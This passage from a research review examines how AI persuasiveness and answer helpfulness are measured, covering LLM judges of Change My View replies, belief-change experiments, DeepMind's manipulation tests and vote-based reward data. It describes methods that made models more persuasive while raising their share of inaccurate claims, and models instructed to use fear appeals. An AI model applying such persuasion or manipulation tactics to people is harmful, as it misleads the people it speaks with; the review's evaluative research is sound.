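Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model would make these tests cheaper still. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested how well this works on 3,016 pairs of direct replies to r/ChangeMyView posts. In each pair, only one reply had won a delta from the post's author. Eight language models played the author and judged each reply separately, deciding whether it had changed their view.

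The models agreed only slightly with the real authors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had won a delta, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and kappa equals twice the model's accuracy minus one. GPT-4o-mini was therefore right about 54% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 59%.

If an evaluator used GPT-5.5 to choose between the two replies in each pair, and tossed a coin whenever it gave both the same verdict, they would be right about 59% of the time, close to the 58% that O'Keefe found for human ratings of messages. This is no better than choosing the longer reply, which was right for about 60% of Tan and colleagues' pairs, although they selected their pairs differently.

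The models' verdicts also depended heavily on the role they were given. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite played the post's author, it judged that about 80% of replies had changed its view. When Chen and colleagues asked it to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer, the figure fell to about 20% for the same replies. In fact, 50% of them had changed the author's view. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. An evaluator could therefore make a set of arguments look very persuasive or very weak by rewording the instructions.

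Combining several models would probably not help much, because their judgments matched one another considerably more than they matched the authors'. The models' judgments also had some patterns in common that the authors' did not. Replies that used different words from the post were more likely to win a delta, as Tan and colleagues had also found, but the models were less likely to rate them as persuasive. Replies that relied only on emotion won deltas 42% of the time, while the models accepted them 24% of the time on average. This comparison is rough because only about 1% of replies relied only on emotion.

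No judge could match the deltas perfectly, because the models had no information about an author beyond the post and deltas miss some changes of mind. Chen and colleagues compared the models with the posts' authors, not with human observers, so their results don't show that crowdworkers would do better. GPT-5.5 had the highest agreement of the eight models, and newer models may improve on it.

Researchers sometimes check a model's judgements of persuasiveness against other data, but those data have to measure persuasion. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which election adverts that a language model classified as highly persuasive had received more spending and more views. Campaigns pay for views, so this may show only that the model's judgements agreed with the campaigns' own judgements about which adverts to promote.

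### The case for cheap tests

Singh and colleagues argue that experiments on people are too expensive to repeat for every model, topic and audience, and that what persuades people changes over time. Researchers can run an automatic benchmark on each new model within hours and compare the results directly. Singh and colleagues also doubt that expert judgement is a good substitute for these experiments, because the amount that marketers at one large company spent on an advert correlated at only 0.04 to 0.21 with measures of its performance, such as clicks and cost per purchase.

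Likes also come from people using a website normally, whereas participants in an experiment know they are being studied and have to read messages they might otherwise scroll past. A company that wants more engagement with its tweets has a good reason to use PersuasionBench, because likes are part of what it wants. But only the original tweets earned real likes, so the company would have to post a model's versions to find out whether they do better.

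Tests with outside raters also have an ethical advantage. The University of Zurich team deceived people on r/ChangeMyView, but OpenAI could compare its models with people on the forum without deceiving anyone there. Singh and colleagues point out that testing AI disinformation on the public could cause the harm that researchers want to prevent.

These tests may also be useful as an early warning. If one model scores at the 85th percentile and the next scores at the 99th with the same posts and similar evaluators, something about the writing has changed, and the developer has a reason to run an experiment that measures beliefs. A low score is less reassuring, because evaluators may mark down a blunt reply that would have changed the poster's mind. A developer who runs the experiment only on high-scoring models would miss such cases.

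## What do AI persuasion tests find when they record belief change, and what do they miss?

To find out whether an AI's arguments change minds, researchers can ask people what they believe before and after they meet those arguments. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Participants say how much they agree with a claim, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group or a control group.
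3. The treatment group reads an AI's argument for the claim or discusses the claim with the AI. The control group usually reads or talks about something unrelated.
4. Everyone rates the claim again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated effect.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers could compare only the final ratings. But most differences between people's final ratings come from what they already believed, and adjusting for a first rating removes much of this variation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, the adjustment removes 81% of the variance, so the experiment needs only about a fifth as many people. The drawback is that some participants may stay close to their first rating to seem consistent.

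An invented example shows why the control group matters. A developer tests argument A on people who disagree with its conclusion and argument B on a general sample.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of A | 30 | 39 | +9 |
| Control group for A | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Readers of B | 55 | 62 | +7 |
| Control group for B | 55 | 56 | +1 |

After subtracting the change in each control group, A's effect is 4 points and B's is 6, even though A's raw change was larger. A's control group moved because some people who seemed to disagree had misread the claim or answered carelessly, and their second answers were closer to the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

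### From short arguments to conversations

In April 2024, Anthropic published an early test of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, with 3,832 participants. People and five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, such as that governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, now a very old model, shifted ratings about as much as those by the human writers.

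The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their views. This suggests that careless answers were not a major problem, but it doesn't show how much people's answers would drift on a topic like AI companions, where few have a firm view. Only three people read each argument, so the data are enough to compare models but not individual arguments. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the average of three readers would have a standard error of about 0.6, which is large given that most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all.

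Bai, Voelkel and colleagues used a more informative control in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. In three experiments in late 2022, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated the same policy again. The control group read a message about an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing. Messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points, for an assault weapons ban by 1.8, and for four other policies by an average of 3.2. Messages written by ordinary people raised support by about as much.

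Earlier researchers often asked people only what they thought of an AI's messages. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which people rated GPT-3's vaccine messages as more persuasive than official American ones. Bai and colleagues measured attitudes instead, because a message that people rate more highly doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

One condition in the experiments also tested a form of approval, by having a participant pick one of five AI drafts for other people to read. The chosen messages raised support by 0.94 points more than unselected AI messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88. The experiments were too small to tell whether the choice had no effect or added nearly two points, which would be a lot when the messages' total effects were 2 to 4 points.

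In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message from the same model.

The researchers then looked for ways to make the models more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27%. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but the average gains were smaller. For the most successful method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open models. For models that their developers had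 already trained extensively, it added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8.

More recent models are also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved attitudes 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

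### Persuasive but less accurate

In the 19-model study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used another AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78%.

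Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across their conditions was 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the more persuasive AI would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

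The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In Anthropic's older test, the instruction that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive of four, though the four differed in other ways too. The experiments with expert persuaders suggest that the number of claims matters more than whether they are true. Participants there also seemed largely unable to spot inaccuracy, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up.

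Even a perfect measure of persuasion would be a poor measure of quality. In the 19-model study, choosing replies by predicted belief change made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people before raised the accurate share by 4.9 points but didn't make them clearly more persuasive. An evaluator who used belief change as a label for quality would therefore prefer the method that made the models less accurate.

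### Ratings and belief change in the same conversations

Participants in the experiments with expert persuaders rated both their conversation partner and the policy, so approval can also be compared directly with outcomes. In one experiment, the researchers slowed some of the AI's replies to a human pace and shortened them from about 294 words to 55. The table shows how these limits changed participants' answers, all on 100-point scales.

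| Measure | Change when the AI wrote short, slow replies |
|---|---|
| Strength of the partner's arguments | −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |
| Agreement with the AI's position | −4.2 |

Participants rated the more persuasive version higher on argument strength, learning and even enjoyment, but they rated the less persuasive version as more human. This supports using some ratings to judge persuasiveness, but it is a single comparison between two very different versions. Unlike OpenAI's outside evaluators, the raters were also the people the AI was trying to persuade, so their ratings may partly reflect a change of mind they had already noticed.

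In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The first of two experiments combined five models with three kinds of instruction, making 15 persuasive conditions. Conditions with higher average ratings of how much people had learned also tended to have larger effects on support for the petition, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.85 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

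A correlation of 0.87 means that the condition with the higher learning score would be the more persuasive of two about 84% of the time, by the formula used earlier for O'Keefe's review. That is far better than the 58% he found for ratings of persuasiveness. But the 15 conditions are not independent tests, because some instructions told the model to provide information, which would raise both learning and support whichever model received them. The same people also supplied both measures, which can inflate the agreement, as it may have in O'Keefe's comparison of attitudes and behaviour. And a model instructed to tell a moving story might persuade people without teaching them anything, which a question about learning would miss.

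Persuasiveness ratings can also change when persuasion doesn't. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupils. Before participants knew about this, the data raised the chatbot's average rating from 2.3 to 3.8 out of 7. After the researchers told them, the difference shrank to 0.3 points and ratings fell overall, but people's attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. They may have disliked the monitoring without resisting the arguments. The study is too small to settle this, and participants were always told halfway through, so boredom could also have lowered the ratings.

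In *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) report that AI authors beat human authors on every measure, but by less on attitudes and behaviour than on message quality. They conclude that message quality isn't an effective measure of persuasion. The evidence in their short conference summary doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the quality ratings exaggerated the AI authors' lead but still correctly ranked them first.

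Research summaries can also blur the distinction between persuasion and approval. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes both experiments that recorded attitudes, intentions or compliance and some that recorded only how effective people thought a message was. It prioritizes intentions and compliance where a study measured them, but its average still partly reflects approval.

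### Pleasing the researcher, and fading

Participants may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. A control group doesn't fully solve this problem, because people who read an argument for a smoking ban can probably guess what the experiment is about more easily than people in the control group who read about skiing.

Following up months later is a better check. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the expert-persuader experiments about the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable.

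The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness, which is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that faded, or answers that participants never quite believed, and the follow-up can't separate the two. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is more reliable than the size of either effect. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, so a wish to please should have inflated both results by a similar amount.

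The timing of the second rating therefore matters a lot. In the 19-model study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, compared with about 15% of the AI's effect here after a longer gap. An evaluator who cares about a vote next week could reasonably use a different figure from one who cares about lasting beliefs.

A single session also can't show what happens when people talk to an AI repeatedly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that an AI became less persuasive over successive interactions in the same experiment, while human persuaders did not. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues had 770 Italians talk to an AI once a week for four weeks. The participants' convictions stayed largely stable, but everyone talked to an AI, so the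 study can't show whether their convictions would have changed without it.

### Ceilings, averages and paid attention

People who already agree with a claim have little room to agree more. Suppose two arguments each close a fifth of the gap between their readers' starting point and full agreement on a 100-point scale. If the first argument's readers start at 40 and the second's at 85, their agreement rises by 12 points and 3 points respectively. Judged by average change, the first argument would look four times as persuasive.

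This *ceiling effect* may partly explain why, in the expert-persuader experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed and 3.7 among those relatively supportive. But Bai and colleagues found that AI-written messages moved people more if they already supported the policy. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction and do better to compare arguments on the same claim, with readers who start from similar positions.

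An average change in belief can hide different kinds of movement. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, an experiment with 304 people, separated switching sides from becoming more or less sure. Very confident AI answers tended to shift how sure people were but were less effective at making them switch sides. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. In an average, they count as people who resisted the argument.

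The experiments also paid people for their attention. In the 19-model study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. Many were probably interested, but they had all signed up for a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade most may also be the hardest to get people to have in daily life.

If a conversation moves participants by 10 points but only 1 in 50 people invited takes part, the average effect is 0.2 points per person invited. A short post that moves its readers by 2 points and reaches 1 in 5 people has an average effect of 0.4 points, twice as large. Likes and views may help to estimate what share of people a message reaches, even if they are a poor guide to how much it persuades them.

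### From belief to action

Google DeepMind recorded choices as well as beliefs when it tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The study covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked to a version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Others talked to a version with the same goal but no such instructions. The control group read cards with one-sided information.

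Participants then chose whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. They also chose what to do with bonus money, up to $3 in the American policy task, which they could give to a charity, invest or exchange for a trial of a supplement. The charities, investments and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until afterwards. The table compares the AI with the cards.

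| Subject | Beliefs | Commitment in principle | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI had more effect | AI had more effect | No clear difference |
| Investments | AI had more effect | No clear difference | AI had more effect |
| Supplements | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

For supplements, the AI version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference. The researchers note that the cards were unusually effective in this case, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Comparing the AI with persuasive cards tests whether it persuades more than other material would, while comparing it with an unrelated text about skiing tests whether it persuades at all.

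The belief measures could also miss large changes. Participants who started on the opposite side from the AI counted as persuaded only if they crossed the midpoint of 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 5 to 45 did not.

The study also tested another common proxy, the number of manipulative tactics in the text. On public policy, 30% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained at least one tactic, compared with 9% from the other version. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effects on beliefs or choices. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring both tactics and effects, because a manipulative reply can wrong someone even if it fails to persuade them.

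The petition experiments had higher stakes, since participants had to submit their real name and email address to an outside website. In the second experiment, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But a condition's effect on support poorly predicted its effect on signing. The two effects correlated at 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Ratings of learning, which had tracked support closely, correlated with signing at about −0.15 in both experiments.

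Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that tests of attitudes could badly misjudge an AI's effect on behaviour. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this. With only 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and O'Keefe found that attitudes and behaviour matched much better across many earlier experiments. The results for individual strategies give stronger evidence. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the other strategies.

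A likely reason is that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but raised signing mostly among those who did. The researchers found that a ceiling on the attitude scale could not explain this difference. A supporter who is persuaded to sign may report the same opinion before and after the conversation, and a test that records only beliefs would then count that conversation as a failure.

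Measuring attitudes can still be enough for a broad comparison. The AI moved people's policy views 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, it also persuaded people to give an average of about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Measuring beliefs would have been enough to identify the right winner there, but might not have been for the petition strategies, whose effects on signing were much closer together.

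## Do forum votes measure how helpful an answer is?

Question-and-answer sites collect many votes but rarely record whether an answer helped the person who asked. Since at least 2021, AI developers have used those votes to teach models which answers are helpful.

### How votes became training data

Paid judgements are expensive, so in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first trained a reward model on millions of pairs of texts that people had already ranked in some way, then fitted it to thousands of human judgements. The largest source, with 5.8 million pairs, was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one.

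Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a tutorial for developers, explains how to train a reward model on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers and then use its rewards to train a language model. The tutorial treats the higher-scored answer in each pair as the preferred one.

Researchers at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset for the same purpose. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. The preferred comment in each pair is meant to be the more helpful one. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange and has more than a million pairs.

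About 11% of the pairs in the first dataset come from r/ChangeMyView. Wei and colleagues had used karma on that forum as a label for persuasiveness and the Stanford researchers used it as a label for helpfulness, but the voters didn't know about either definition.

### Two rules for choosing the better answer

To allow for the extra exposure that early comments get, the Stanford researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. (One line of their documentation states the rule the other way round, but the introduction and the data fields agree on this version.)

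Suppose someone asks how to rescue a sauce that has split. Comment A appears one hour after the question and ends up with 41 points. Comment B appears five hours after the question and ends up with 61. B scored higher despite having less time to collect votes, so the dataset includes the pair and labels B as the preferred comment. If B had finished with 31 points, the researchers would have dropped the pair, since A's lead might have come from its extra four hours.

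The rule removes the advantage of being posted earlier, but the later comment can still get more readers. Every Reddit comment starts with one point, so two quick votes might move B to the top. If 1,200 people then read B and 60 upvote it, while 400 read A and 40 upvote it, B counts as the "more helpful" comment, although 10% of A's readers upvoted it and only 5% of B's did. The rule also doesn't correct for herding or for readers' habit of upvoting what they agree with. Stanford's documentation acknowledges the herding and warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

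The rule may also create a new bias, because it almost always makes the later comment the winner. Later comments are more likely to mention or correct earlier ones, so a reward model could learn that phrases such as "the other answers are missing something" predict a win, whether or not the comment is useful.

Askell and colleagues used a different rule for Stack Exchange, where the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. An answer's score is log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it. Answers with negative votes get −1. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores. Here is how the rule would treat three invented answers:

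| Answer | Posted | Votes | Accepted? | log₂(1 + votes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After ten minutes | 40 | No | 5.36 | 5 |
| B | The next day | 12 | Yes | 3.70 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| C | A year later | 12 | No | 3.70 | 4 |

A and B tie, so they don't form a pair, but both beat C. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling an answer's votes, so the answer with the most votes doesn't always outrank the one the asker accepted. Rounding also turns many small differences in votes into ties. Answers with 12 and 20 votes both score 4, although an answer with 21 votes scores lower than one with 22.

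This rule doesn't account for timing. C may be the best of the three answers and have few votes only because it was posted a year late. The Stanford rule would have excluded the pair of A and C.

Earlier answers tend to get higher scores on these sites. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on Mathematics Stack Exchange. The earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3% of pairs, and in 76.4% of those where the scores differed by at least five. The longer answer had the higher score in only 52.9%. Some of the early advantage may be deserved, since people who know a subject well can answer quickly. Still, someone who always picked the earlier answer would match about two-thirds of the vote labels without reading either answer.

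### Accepted answers and secure answers

The asker has the problem and can try out the solution, so acceptance should be a better sign that an answer works than a bystander's vote. But an asker may accept the first thing that works, and an answer can stop working later. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), 44.1% of the obsolete answers were accepted ones. That figure alone doesn't show that acceptance is uninformative, because it would have to be compared with the share of current answers that were accepted. More troubling, over half of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when posted.

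Security answers allow a stricter test of votes, because experts can check code against known rules. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) labelled Java code in 1,429 Stack Overflow answers as secure or insecure. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
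| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Share accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% |

Acceptance was unrelated to security, and insecure answers had an average score almost three times as high as secure ones. Insecure answers also had about twice as many views, which explains part of the difference in scores but not obviously all of it. A few very popular answers could also dominate the averages. The researchers judged answers from as early as 2008 by later security standards, so some insecure answers may simply be old ones that had more time to gather votes. The sample covers only code that appeared in at least two similar versions, which may not be typical of the site.

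A common kind of insecure code tells a program to trust every security certificate. A programmer stuck on a certificate error may well accept and upvote an answer with this code because it makes the error disappear. But the code harms later users of the program, who never vote on the answer. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work that found insecure Stack Overflow code in 196,403 Android apps. An accepted answer can therefore solve the asker's immediate problem and still be bad advice.

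Software maintainers' decisions are also a limited measure of quality. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into a project. They have to maintain the code afterwards, so a merge should be better evidence of quality than a vote. Spangher and colleagues ran projects' automatic tests before and after roughly 50,000 proposed changes, and 1.8% of the changes caused a test that had passed to fail. Maintainers rejected 19.4% of those changes, compared with 15.4% of all changes. Some tests fail because a change is meant to alter how the program behaves, but the small difference suggests that merging depends mostly on other things, such as a project's priorities.

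Expert grading avoids some of these problems but takes longer. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), researchers hired experts in seven fields to choose between highly upvoted answers and answers with fewer upvotes. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, probably far longer than most voters spend. The researchers describe upvotes as "a noisy proxy to answer quality".

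### Predicting a vote is not validating it

Stanford trained a model on its dataset and on ratings of chatbot answers, and the model picks the preferred comment in 72.8% of test pairs. Tests like this, which check one measure of approval against another, show that votes are fairly predictable but not that they track helpfulness.

The same caution applies to Spangher and colleagues' much larger study, which covers 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics to jokes. They tested how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. For each kind of preference, they compared three models. The first used only *verifiable* features, which a program can check, such as whether a formula is well formed. The second added *articulable* criteria, which people can put into words and a language model can score, such as whether each step of an argument follows. The full model learned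 from the texts themselves, so it could also pick up *tacit* preferences that nobody had managed to write down.

The table gives results for the two sites where they studied acceptance, votes and bounties. A bounty is reputation points that a user offers for an answer and awards to the one they choose. Each number is an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one (0.5 for guessing).

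| Signal | Verifiable features | With articulable criteria | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow: accepted | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stack Overflow: bounty | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Stack Overflow: votes | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics: accepted | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics: bounty | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics: votes | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Each row shows only how well a model can predict that signal from the text. The high AUCs for bounties therefore don't show that bounties are the best measure of a good answer. If everyone on a site upvoted the longest answer, a model could predict votes perfectly, but the votes would measure only length. The rows also don't show how often votes and acceptance agree, because each row has its own sample and its own model. On the mathematics site the two labels overlap, since an "accepted" answer also needed a score of at least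 3.

For the mathematics site, Spangher and colleagues listed 36 variables that they considered irrelevant to quality, including an answer's position and the number of rival answers. When they removed everything in the text model's predictions that these variables could explain, its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.58 for votes and from 0.64 to 0.58 for acceptance. The model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in both cases. This correction is deliberately severe, because it also removes any sign of real quality that goes along with being first. Still, the similar drops give no reason to think that these variables influence acceptance on this site much less than they influence votes.

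Acceptance there also had little to do with the kinds of correctness a program could check. The researchers' automatic checks predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.55, perhaps because most answers were correct or because the checks were too crude to catch mistakes in an informal proof.

On the mathematics site, the preferences behind votes were harder to put into words than those behind acceptance. Criteria that could be stated in words captured 92% of the full model's advantage over guessing for acceptance, but 74% for votes. Across all the fields, community votes were the hardest kind of preference to articulate and expert selections the easiest. The unexplained part of a vote may be a real virtue that is hard to name, such as an elegant argument, or a bias that nobody thought to list, and training a model on votes reinforces both.

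### Reviews that agree with the reader

Amazon asks its customers "Was this review helpful to you?", which is a more precise question than Reddit asks. It also used to display how many people had answered and how many had said yes. An evaluator can use those counts to calculate the share of yes votes, which doesn't grow just because more people see a review.

*How Opinions are Received by Online Communities* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues, 2009) studied about a million book reviews, each with at least ten votes on whether it was helpful. The further a review's star rating was from the book's average, the smaller its share of yes votes tended to be. Reviews slightly below the average did worse than reviews slightly above it.

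Reviewers with unusual opinions may just write worse reviews. To test this, the researchers used reviews that people had copied from one product to another, and found 8,313 pairs in which at least 70% of the sentences were nearly identical. One review said a Chinese course would give buyers a "skull splitting migraine headache", and it also appeared under a Korean course with the name of the language changed. It got 26 yes votes out of 30 under the Chinese course and 7 out of 11 under the Korean one.

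Chance could easily explain the difference in that one pair, but across all the pairs, the copy whose rating was closer to its product's average tended to get the larger share of yes votes. This is better evidence than most studies of voting offer, because the two copies in each pair have almost the same text. However, a copied review may really be less useful on a page for a product it doesn't fit, so this isn't quite a controlled experiment.

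People might vote a review helpful because it matches the consensus or because it matches their own opinion. Books that divide readers help to separate these explanations. Suppose 60% of readers would give a book five stars and 40% would give it one, for an average of 3.4. A three-star review is closest to the average but matches nobody's opinion, so it should do best if people vote for the consensus and worst if they vote for their own view. On the most divisive books, reviews near the average did worse than reviews on either side. A simple model by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, in which people find a review helpful if its rating is close to their own, reproduces this pattern.

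They also discuss an earlier study in which annotators graded 4,909 camera reviews for thoroughness, and the grades matched the votes poorly. They point out that the voters weren't necessarily wrong, because Amazon had never told voters that helpful meant thorough. Even with a shared definition, two of the annotators disagreed on one review in eight.

### Where votes carry useful information

The best evidence for votes comes from Askell and colleagues, who trained reward models on pairs of posts ranked by votes before training them on new tasks, such as predicting which of two summaries people would prefer. This first step reduced the number of human judgements the models needed to learn those tasks. Stack Exchange and Reddit votes each helped on their own, so votes must contain some information that applies to other judgements of text.

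The training method also mattered. A model trained only to tell winning texts from losing ones started out better than a model never trained on the votes, but ended up worse after training on more human judgements. Training on votes helped reliably only when the model also learned to imitate the winning texts. Askell and colleagues suspect that otherwise it relied on trivial features such as length.

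In academic research, popularity and expert opinion partly overlap. Spangher and colleagues treat citations as a kind of community vote, and found that the features of a paper that predict citations partly match those that predict prizes, with a rank correlation of 0.47. On Stack Overflow, reputation comes largely from upvotes. Of the Java security answers that Fischer and colleagues checked there, 45% were insecure, compared with 36% of those by highly reputable users. But only 72 answers came from such users, so the difference could be due to chance.

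Votes probably measure helpfulness best where readers can judge an answer for themselves, or where someone has already removed the bad ones. A cook can find out the same day whether a tip for saving a sauce works, but a programmer who copies insecure code may not discover the problem for years, if at all. Moderators on r/AskHistorians expect answers to cite sources, so voters there choose among comments that have already passed a check.

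## Do users' choices between model answers track how useful the answers are?

Most forum votes come from bystanders, but on Arena, a website for comparing AI models, the person who asked the question chooses between two answers. Voters can't see how other people voted or which models wrote the answers, so herding and reputation should matter much less than on Reddit. However, people can vote as soon as they have read the answers, before finding out whether the advice works.

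Researchers launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and it moved to arena.ai in early 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, over 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million.

### From votes to a ranking

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025, cast on a site where two randomly chosen models answer a user's prompt side by side. The user can pick an answer, declare a tie or reject both, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Users declared a tie in 17% of these votes and rejected both answers in 15%.

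Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives one score to each AI model rather than to each answer. The scores use the same scale as the Elo ratings in PersuasionBench, so a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the decisive votes between them. One score per model is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the same gap in scores can mean different odds, depending on how alike the two models are.

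LMArena describes its mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation of models across diverse domains" in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to critics. It adds that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The model users prefer most is the best one only if users can recognise better answers.

Some evidence suggests that users' choices can track usefulness. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* notes that the site's founders found early votes agreed with expert judgement. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated how much accuracy and features of style influenced the votes. Accuracy mattered most, although users differed widely in how much weight they gave it. The accuracy scores are uncertain. When the researchers grouped them into low, middle and high, a second AI judge agreed with the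 first on about 81% of answers.

### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called *style control*. The usual Bradley–Terry model uses only the two models' scores, *a* and *b*. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

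P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄)))

Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in length, lists, headers or bold text, and each *g* is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their total. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The regression estimates the models' scores and the style effects together. If users tend to prefer longer answers whichever model wrote them, *g*₁ accounts for that tendency, so it no longer raises the scores of models that write long answers.

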